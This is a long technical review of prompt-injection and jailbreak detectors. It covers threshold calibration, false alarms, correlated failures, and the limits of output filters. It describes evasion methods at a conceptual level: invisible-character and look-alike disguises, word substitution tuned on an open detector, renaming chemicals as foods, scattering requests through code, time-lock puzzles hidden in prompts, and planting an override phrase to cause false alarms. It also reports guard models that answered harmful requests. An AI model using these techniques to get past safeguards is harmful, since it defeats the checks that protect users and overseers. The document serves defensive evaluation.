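Agents need detectors with a lower false-positive rate per text, because they read many texts for each task. If errors are independent, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate interrupts about 40% of the tasks in which an agent reads 50 documents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect on AgentDojo. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest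 score to a message confirming a password change.

### Why the rate is hard to lower

A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of attacks and harmless texts follow two bell curves of the same width. A detector that catches 42% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would then catch only about 12% at 0.05%. In the example, it would catch 12 attacks and raise 500 false alarms, so about 2% of its flags would be right, compared with 7.7% if it still caught 42 attacks. To catch 42% at the stricter threshold, the detector would need to separate the two curves much better, with an AUROC of about 0.985 instead of 0.93.

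A real detector can do worse than bell curves suggest, because some harmless texts score as high as the clearest attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 above 98 on ordinary test data. They then gave it 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics, such as a request for help making a legal research tool resistant to manipulation. It rated 32% of them at least 90% likely to be attacks. They also tried every threshold that kept F1 at 95 or above, and the lowest false-positive rate on the 872 prompts from public collections averaged 22.6%. These prompts are a stress test, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower, but a service for programmers or security staff may receive many like them.

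Shire and Kim also added 419 purpose-written harmless prompts of this kind to the training data. False alarms on similar purpose-written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on prompts from public collections they hardly changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. The detector had learned to accept the researchers' way of writing harmless prompts, which didn't help with prompts written by other people. Deployed systems that refuse very little harmless traffic combine several detectors instead of relying on one strict threshold.

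### Setting a threshold from harmless examples

To set a threshold, a developer collects harmless examples (the calibration set), scores them, and puts the threshold where only the permitted share score higher. If C is the calibration set, s(x) the score of example x, and α the permitted false-positive rate, then

threshold = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}).

Q₁₋α is a quantile, the value that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. With 200 examples and α = 5%, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 190th, leaving ten above it. The calculation uses no attacks, so the developer sets the false alarm rate and has to accept whatever detection rate results.

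Setting a threshold for a strict false-alarm rate takes many examples. At α = 1%, only two of the 200 examples lie above the threshold, so its position depends on a couple of unusual prompts. *PVDetector* (2026), which describes a detector for agents with a narrow purpose, reports thresholds for a 1% rate set on only 100 harmless queries. At α = 0.05%, the expected number above the threshold in a set of 200 is 0.1, so the set is too small to locate the threshold. Checking the rate afterwards also takes many examples. If a detector flags none of n harmless examples, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 6,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.05%.

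A detector's false-positive rate can differ widely from its target by chance alone. In a watermark-detection experiment with a target of 5%, *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 2.4% and 8.6% over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples.

More examples reduce this kind of error only if they resemble the traffic that the detector will face. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models during calibration. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

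### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well thresholds carry over from a curated collection of prompts to those of real users. They ran four detectors that use the guarded model's internal state (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) and a windowed perplexity filter. The guarded models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The attacks came from twelve families, including optimised strings, readable templates, translations into Zulu and requests split into parts.

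The researchers first set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written:

| Detector | Lowest false-positive rate on the four models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
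| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance could push a true 5% false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were above 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

Part of the gap arises because MTK and the probe also use Dolly prompts as harmless reference examples, so other Dolly prompts score as especially harmless. But GradSafe and the perplexity filter, which don't use Dolly this way, also exceeded the target on every model. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap, since MTK raised fewer false alarms when the team set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. Nor do hidden jailbreaks among the supposedly harmless WildChat prompts, since removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds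 carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, which suggests that real users' prompts share something that curated instructions lack.

A detector's scores for harmless inputs can vary with the task. *SpecGuard* (2026), which concerns hidden behaviour trained into a model, found that its detector's normal scores differed between structured tasks and open-ended summaries. The detector could still recognise the attacks, but a threshold set on one kind of task didn't suit another.

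Setting the threshold on real prompts brings the false alarms back to about 5%, at the cost of missed attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues switched from Dolly to ToxicChat, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. MTK had caught 39 of 42 GCG attacks on Llama 2 with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported. With the ToxicChat threshold it caught 18. (The comparison with the original result is approximate, because MTK's released code doesn't include the step that sets the threshold.)

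### How a high AUROC can go with almost no detection

On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA, an attack that combines a fixed template with an optimised string. But with thresholds set on real prompts, MTK caught only 0.2% of the attempts.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack. Suppose 100 harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the detector flags any score above 95, which gives five false alarms. If five attacks score 90.5, 91.5, 92.5, 93.5 and 94.5, they outscore 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94 of the harmless prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the detection rate is zero because no attack scores above 95. Lowering the threshold to 90 would catch all five attacks and double the false alarms.

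AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would flag far too much harmless text for any service to use. For a detector with detection rate D at false-positive rate α, the highest possible value is

AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − D).

A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 while catching nothing at a false-positive rate of 5%, or 0.99 while catching nothing at 1%. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant a detection rate of about 63% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Instead, the SAA prompts scored within a narrow range just below the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of them when it flagged 5.4% of the 500 harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%, or 11 more harmless prompts.

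Scores may cluster like this partly because the published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the template and strings with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% on Llama 3, compared with 96.9% without the added strings. The team reused the published strings without re-optimising them for the new requests, so some of these prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks.

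SAA was the most extreme case but not the only one. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 for the Zulu translations but caught only 3.4% of them. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that several prompt injection detectors ranked texts reasonably well but did poorly at strict thresholds.

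A permitted false-positive rate of 1% makes the gap wider. These are the results for Llama 3, averaged over the twelve families except in the last column:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% | Detection at 1% | SAA detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |
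| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |

The probe's 41.6% was the best average for any internal detector on any of the four models, and it is the source of the 42% in the example of one million exchanges. The probe flagged only 0.4% of the harmless test prompts (two of 500). At that rate, the example would have 4,000 false alarms, and 1% of flags would be right. But two prompts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 0.4% from one of 1%.

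The average also overstates the protection, because attackers don't pick a family at random. An attacker using SAA would have got past the probe every time, but the perplexity filter, one of the weaker detectors on average, would have caught every attempt. That is a good reason to combine it with others.

In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), two widely used prompt-injection detectors missed attacks that succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the attacks they caught (37% to 46%). Low detection rates would matter less if most of the missed attacks had failed.

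### Changing the reference examples

MTK's results also depend on the choice of its reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to improve its detection of SAA by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful ones with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. They recalculated the threshold each time and averaged over three versions of the reference set:

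| Model | SAA detection, control | SAA detection, SAA-like references | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

With the new references, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA attacks on Llama 3 and Vicuna to catching all of them, but detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama 2, SAA detection improved and detection of the other families didn't fall. On Mistral, the new references didn't improve SAA detection and removed most of the protection against the other families. New references change the scores of harmless prompts as well as attacks, which moves the threshold, so improving detection of one attack can weaken detection of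 others. A developer who adds examples of the latest jailbreak therefore has to retest the detector on all the old ones.

The random choice of references can matter as much as deliberate changes. On Mistral, MTK detected between 0% and 100% of the same SAA prompts depending on the references drawn, though overall AUROC varied much less. Of 50 random versions of the whole setup, the published one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2, so a typical draw would do somewhat worse.

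### How far the results apply

The four guarded models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may represent attacks more clearly, and a probe trained on many jailbreaks could do better than this one, which was trained on MTK's reference prompts. The team used its own adaptation of HiddenDetect and, on three of the models, of GradSafe. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service. However, the attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, so the detection rates would probably be lower against a determined opponent. The rates also measure how many attack prompts the detectors recognised, not how many harmful answers they prevented, because the team's audit found automated graders unreliable.

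Newer detectors can do much better on some text. In Liu's tests, a 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the AgentDojo injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, and all of the injections in a second agent benchmark. It caught 38% in a third benchmark, which consists of emails, tables and code.

Using a current model does not solve the problem of thresholds either. Abbasi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to run AlignmentCheck, a monitor that checks whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. It flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on another benchmark, where just over a quarter of the harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 32% of its flags would be correct at the AgentDojo rate and 5.4% at the higher rate.

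### What a detector's report should state

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting results at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and Abbasi and colleagues add that precision means little without the attack share and the mix of harmless texts. Together with the sampling problems above, this means that a useful report states:

- where the harmless calibration examples came from, how many there were, and whether any also served as training or reference data
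- the intended false-positive rate and the rate measured on separate, realistic traffic, with its margin of error
- the detection rate for each attack family at that threshold, including the worst
- the share of flags that would be right at several attack rates, and which kinds of harmless text the calculation assumes
- for agents, the share of harmless tasks that false alarms would stop
- for detectors that use reference examples, how much the results vary between random selections

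AUROC is still worth reporting because it helps diagnose a low detection rate. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 against SAA on Llama 3, so it scored the attacks below nearly all harmless prompts, and no useful threshold could fix that. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the same attacks, so a service could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, if it can tolerate the extra false alarms.

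## Why can the detector be fooled along with the model it guards?

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the attack that works on the guarded model also gets a low score from the detector. This can happen because the two models share a weakness, because they process the same characters differently, because the detector receives only part of the conversation, or because the text diverts a guard model from its classification task. These causes need different repairs. Replacing the detector with another company's model may help with a shared weakness, but not if the detector never receives the prompt needed to interpret the answer.

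### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose a guarded model fails on a share p₁ of attacks, its detector fails on a share p₂, and the two kinds of failure have a correlation of ρ. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that get past two such layers as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the model and the detector each fail on 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, the share is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, the same as with no detector.

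Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies train them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. The comparison with random choice overstates what the models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to people as well as models.

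*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared mistakes also affect models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

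None of these studies concerns safety verdicts. In a more direct example, *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) report getting the same text past both a model and the model-based judge in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. The paper was published by HiddenLayer, a vendor of AI security products.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often actual safeguards fail together. They protected Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model with weak refusal training, with seven safeguards: an 8B guard model, a windowed perplexity filter, a test for odd tokens, two probes at different layers, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM. They ran a search program against each safeguard three independent times to find jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation between successful attacks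 ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

Much of the apparent shared weakness on Vicuna arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. When the researchers allowed for the differences between requests, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only about a third of the correlation, and attacks succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison of pairs.

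The guard model held up much better than Vicuna. The program produced 800 jailbreaks across all the searches. About 74% worked on the unprotected model, but the guard blocked 786 of the 800. A text that fools one model therefore doesn't necessarily fool another trained separately as a classifier. However, the guard succeeded partly because it was strict. With it in place, 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% without it. The guard also did worse against a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. These attacks succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first kind.

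A probe is less independent, since it reads the guarded model's own activations. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but only 30 of the 800 jailbreaks, although the program had aimed just 100 of them at that probe. The jailbreaks had shifted the activations into the range that the probe classifies as harmless. The harmless-sounding sentences that the program put before each request may have been enough to cause this shift.

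### Characters that two models process differently

A detector can also fail on text that the guarded model interprets correctly. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Two models often have different tokenizers, and one may discard or misinterpret characters that the other preserves. If an attacker hides an instruction in such characters, the detector may receive only the harmless remainder while a large guarded model recovers the instruction. Even when both models receive all the characters, a small detector may miss the instruction because its training data included no such spellings.

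Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. They altered each text in two ways. Twelve character-level methods replaced letters with look-alikes, inserted invisible characters or otherwise disguised the text. Eight word-level methods identified the words that most influenced a detector's verdict and replaced or misspelled them. The character-level methods need no knowledge of the detector, while the word-level ones work best with its confidence scores. These are the average shares of altered attacks that the detectors classified as harmless:

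| Detector | Characters altered, injections | Characters altered, jailbreaks | Words altered, injections | Words altered, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0% | 91.7% | 14.8% | 35.6% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.3% | 51.4% | 95.2% | 24.4% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 13.0% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.4% | 73.1% | 2.8% | 12.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.3% | n/a | 67.9% | n/a |
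| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | n/a | 72.5% | n/a | 65.2% |

The most effective method hid the text in invisible codes attached to an emoji and evaded every detector every time. Randomly deleting characters was the least effective, with average evasion rates of 27% for injections and 8% for jailbreaks.

Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a detector classified the altered text as harmless, whether or not a guarded model could still follow the instruction. An attack fails if the text gets past the detector but confuses the guarded model, so the success rate against a complete system must be lower than these rates. Several of the researchers work for Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI.

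The results also show that developers can repair much of this weakness. The second version of ProtectAI's detector missed 20% of injections with altered characters, compared with 77% for the first, but it still missed 68% of those with altered words. A system can also clean the text before the detector reads it, for example by removing invisible characters and converting look-alikes to ordinary letters. The guarded model must receive the cleaned copy too, or the disguised instruction will still reach it. Cleaning can damage legitimate text in other scripts, and it doesn't help against synonyms.

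An attacker can also use one detector to prepare an attack on another. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, so researchers used ProtectAI v2, which can be downloaded openly, to find the most influential words. For injections, this raised the success rate of seven of the eight word-level methods against Azure, in one case from 62% to 72%. For jailbreaks, the largest increase was from 15% to 19%, a difference of only three prompts out of 78.

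### Meaning that depends on the prompt

Suppose a user tells a model to call one chemical "flour", another "sugar" and a piece of laboratory equipment "the oven". A detector that receives only the answer gets what looks like a cake recipe. Training the detector on more harmful answers would not solve this, because the same text could be a real recipe, and the information that makes it harmful is in the prompt.

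Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers used this weakness against Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which examined the prompt and the answer separately. Some attackers replaced the names of sensitive chemicals with names of foods or used riddles and metaphors. Others scattered a harmful request in small pieces through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, so that the prompt looked harmless to the input classifier, and asked the guarded model to put the pieces together. Asking the model to disguise its answer could then get the answer past the output classifier. A capable detector can still recognise some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the answer alone.

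An exchange classifier can compare an answer with the prompt that defined the answer's terms. But it has no access to what the user asked in other conversations, and it can't determine what a person will do with the answer.

### Guards that answer the request

Guard models built from chatbots have an additional weakness, because their training as classifiers may not fully replace the chatbot's habit of answering. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful request as business, research or another plausible purpose. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

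The comparison is uneven because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, while only ten of the new ones are. A guard that rarely flags anything gets those 500 right and then seems to collapse on the new set. Young's separate accuracy figures for harmless and harmful prompts make it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
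|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The estimates confirm the large drop for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model. LlamaGuard-3-8B hardly got worse, because it had already missed most harmful prompts in the public set.

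Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on public prompts, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder to judge. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. A person trained to spot fraud might refuse, but the question breaks no rule in a typical list of forbidden content. Some of the "missed" prompts may therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than a failure to recognise harm.

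Two guard models sometimes answered the user instead of classifying the request. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young reports that the answers included manipulation scripts and disinformation articles. A program identified these cases by their long, conversational style, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The test limited each response to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which left little room for a complete article.

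The guard's response normally goes to a program that looks for a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", not to the user. If the guard answers the request instead of classifying it, the answer does harm mainly if the program treats a missing verdict as permission. This could matter a great deal for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which correctly blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, apparently leaving more than a third without a usable verdict. Blocking prompts when the verdict is missing is safer, but it also refuses harmless users whenever the guard fails to give one. Llama Guard's scoring compares only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", so it always produces a score, although the score may mean little if the guard was about to write something else.

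A guard's performance can also depend on the wording of its own instructions. When Young tried seven prompt templates, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Attacks that make a detector block harmless users

Some attackers may want the detector to raise an alarm. For example, a shopping assistant might read customer reviews after a detector checks each page. A competitor could post a product review that contains an obvious order to ignore all previous instructions. If the system discards flagged pages, the product disappears from the assistant's recommendations. If it stops the whole task, customers can no longer ask about the product. A clumsy injection is enough because the guarded model doesn't have to obey it.

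The windowed perplexity filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment blocked every request that ended in one string of gibberish, although the string made the unprotected Vicuna comply only 32% of the time. Because a windowed filter scores short passages separately, the same string in a shared document would probably make it block harmless questions about the document as well.

Stricter defences make it easier to obstruct other users by triggering false alarms. A lower threshold gives the attacker more ways to trigger one. If any one of several detectors can block a request, the attacker has to trigger only one of them, whereas getting a harmful answer requires getting past them all. Stored text can make the obstruction last. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, also check saved memories, so a passage planted there could trigger them again in later conversations.

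A system can limit the damage by removing only the flagged passage and telling the user where it came from. The attacker may still hide a particular page, but can't stop the whole task. Suspending accounts after several flags would be riskier, because someone could get a stranger suspended by sending them a document that triggers those flags.

### Can a filter judge meaning from text alone?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their first argument concerns requests that contain computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour.

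No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. If one could, it could be run on a program that runs another program X in isolation and then deletes a file. Its verdict would reveal whether X ever finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every X. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes programs with unlimited memory. Like the proof in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, it doesn't establish how often a checker would err. It also allows a system to reject any program that the checker can't resolve.

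Their second argument applies to answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code to its answer if the user asks it to.
- The filter sees only the finished answer and doesn't know which code the user has in mind.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

Suppose the policy allows a weather report and forbids a certain chemical formula. In some code, the weather report stands for the formula, and the user might know that code. The filter can't rule this out, so under the third assumption it has to block the weather report. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

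The proof allows any code, including one in which a weather report stands for an entire formula. But a user who has that codebook already has the formula, so they learn nothing from the answer. To learn something new, an attacker needs a general code, such as a cipher that works on any text. The output of a simple cipher looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. A code that disguises information as ordinary prose usually makes the answer longer and gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers need a general code and that models may not apply one reliably, although tools for running programs make this easier.

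The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer, since the prompt may explain the code. It doesn't cover detectors that use the model's activations either. It also allows for a perfectly safe system that gives only answers approved in advance, but such a system would be little more than a lookup table.

In the third argument, the attacker divides a forbidden task into harmless parts and asks for each in a separate conversation. For instance, a malicious program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. No check of a single exchange can prevent this if every part is permissible. But the attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the parts, which is sometimes what makes the task difficult. At the extreme, a user could request each letter of the alphabet separately, but would already need to know the forbidden text to put the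 letters in order.

The most extreme version needs only two permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to convert a forbidden text into binary digits and reveal one digit per conversation. With eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. The requests would also have to get past any prompt check, and a service that monitors accounts across conversations could detect the pattern.

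### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers want detectors to use much less compute than the models they guard. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof applies to filters that can't inspect the model's internal workings, and it assumes that the innocent prompts are varied enough and that time-lock puzzles exist.

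A time-lock puzzle takes little work to create but a long time to solve. The sender chooses two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n, together with a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to square the number t times, one step after another, keeping only the remainder each time. The sender can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

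Suppose p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n is 55. Starting from 2, the slow method gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The sender knows that (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40 to get a remainder of 24, and finds directly that 2²⁴ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the slow method can take as long as the sender likes, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the previous one.

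To attack a model, the sender encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The sender runs a language model with this string in place of the random numbers it normally uses to choose each token from its computed probabilities. This model writes an innocent-looking prompt whose word choices encode the string. The guarded model recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

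Ball and colleagues construct the guarded model in this proof to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, so the theorem doesn't show that any existing model is vulnerable in this way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed contrived have later led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. They also prove versions of the theorem for much more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker by using a secret key.

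Disguised text already exploits a more ordinary gap of the same kind, because a large model can sometimes decode it when a small detector can't. The theorem suggests that attackers can keep exploiting such a gap as long as the detector has much less computing power than the model. But the proof doesn't cover a detector that reads the guarded model's activations after the model has decoded the text, so such a detector may avoid the problem. The theorem also doesn't apply if the filter has as much computing power as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model instead of the filter.

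Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct a second one whose answers count as harmful but look the same to any efficient filter as the first model's harmless answers. Whether an answer counts as harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in it, which would take any efficient filter far too long to solve. The result matters little for weapon instructions, since instructions that nobody can decode in a reasonable time are useless. It fits better with harm that appears only when people act on an answer, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

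The proofs support the claim that no efficient external filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. This is narrower than the stated conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe, since a filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers don't need a perfect filter if an attack takes more effort than it is worth. Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that developers treat the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

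Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that better detectors take more work to fool. In their tests, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks that got past the separate input and output classifiers and obtained answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' own estimates. Against an exchange classifier they found only one, which took 100 hours.

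One jailbreak is too few for a reliable comparison, and the broader count of serious attacks is also inconclusive. Red-teamers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally strong, we would expect about four in the second test, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five.

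Attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Someone who relied on such answers for a dangerous procedure would get many steps wrong. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the large difference between the two attacks suggests other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

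A hundred hours of work would deter most people who want a single answer, but a well-funded group could put in that time, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it freely. Attackers who automate the search and adapt it to the detector may also need far less time than the red-teamers did.

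## How is a detector tested against an attacker who adapts to it?

How much work an attack takes depends on who is attacking, how many attempts they get and what they learn from each one. Many published tests leave all of this out. The researchers run a collection of known jailbreaks or injections through the defended system once and report the share that succeeded.

### Why old attacks overstate protection

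A static test like this can make it look as if a detector stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. Nasr and colleagues tried AgentDojo's standard injection on a GPT-5 Mini agent with no detector, and the injection never succeeded. A program that kept revising its injections succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. If a detector had been added to this agent, the static test would have shown an attack success rate of 0% even if the detector flagged nothing.

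Developers also train defences on published attacks much like those in the tests. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the rate was 96% against the revising program. Nasr and colleagues point out that image recognition researchers had already run into this problem. Training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones, but it helped to generate new attacks against the current version of the model throughout its training.

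### What a test has to specify

A tester first decides what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and receives either probabilities or just the finished output. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. They assume this because designs leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy may then fail all at once.

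The feedback an attacker gets from a detector matters as much as what they know about it. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.88 after a change of wording knows that the change helped, but one who sees only "blocked" both times can't tell.

The attacker's budget, which can be a number of attempts, hours of work or an amount of computing, has a large effect on the result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of attempts is also given.

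Finally, the tester must decide what counts as a successful attack. Getting a text past the detector is the weakest criterion, since the guarded model may still refuse or misunderstand it. The table compares a static test with two adaptive ones: the search program that Nasr and colleagues used on agents, and the paid programme in which people attacked Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

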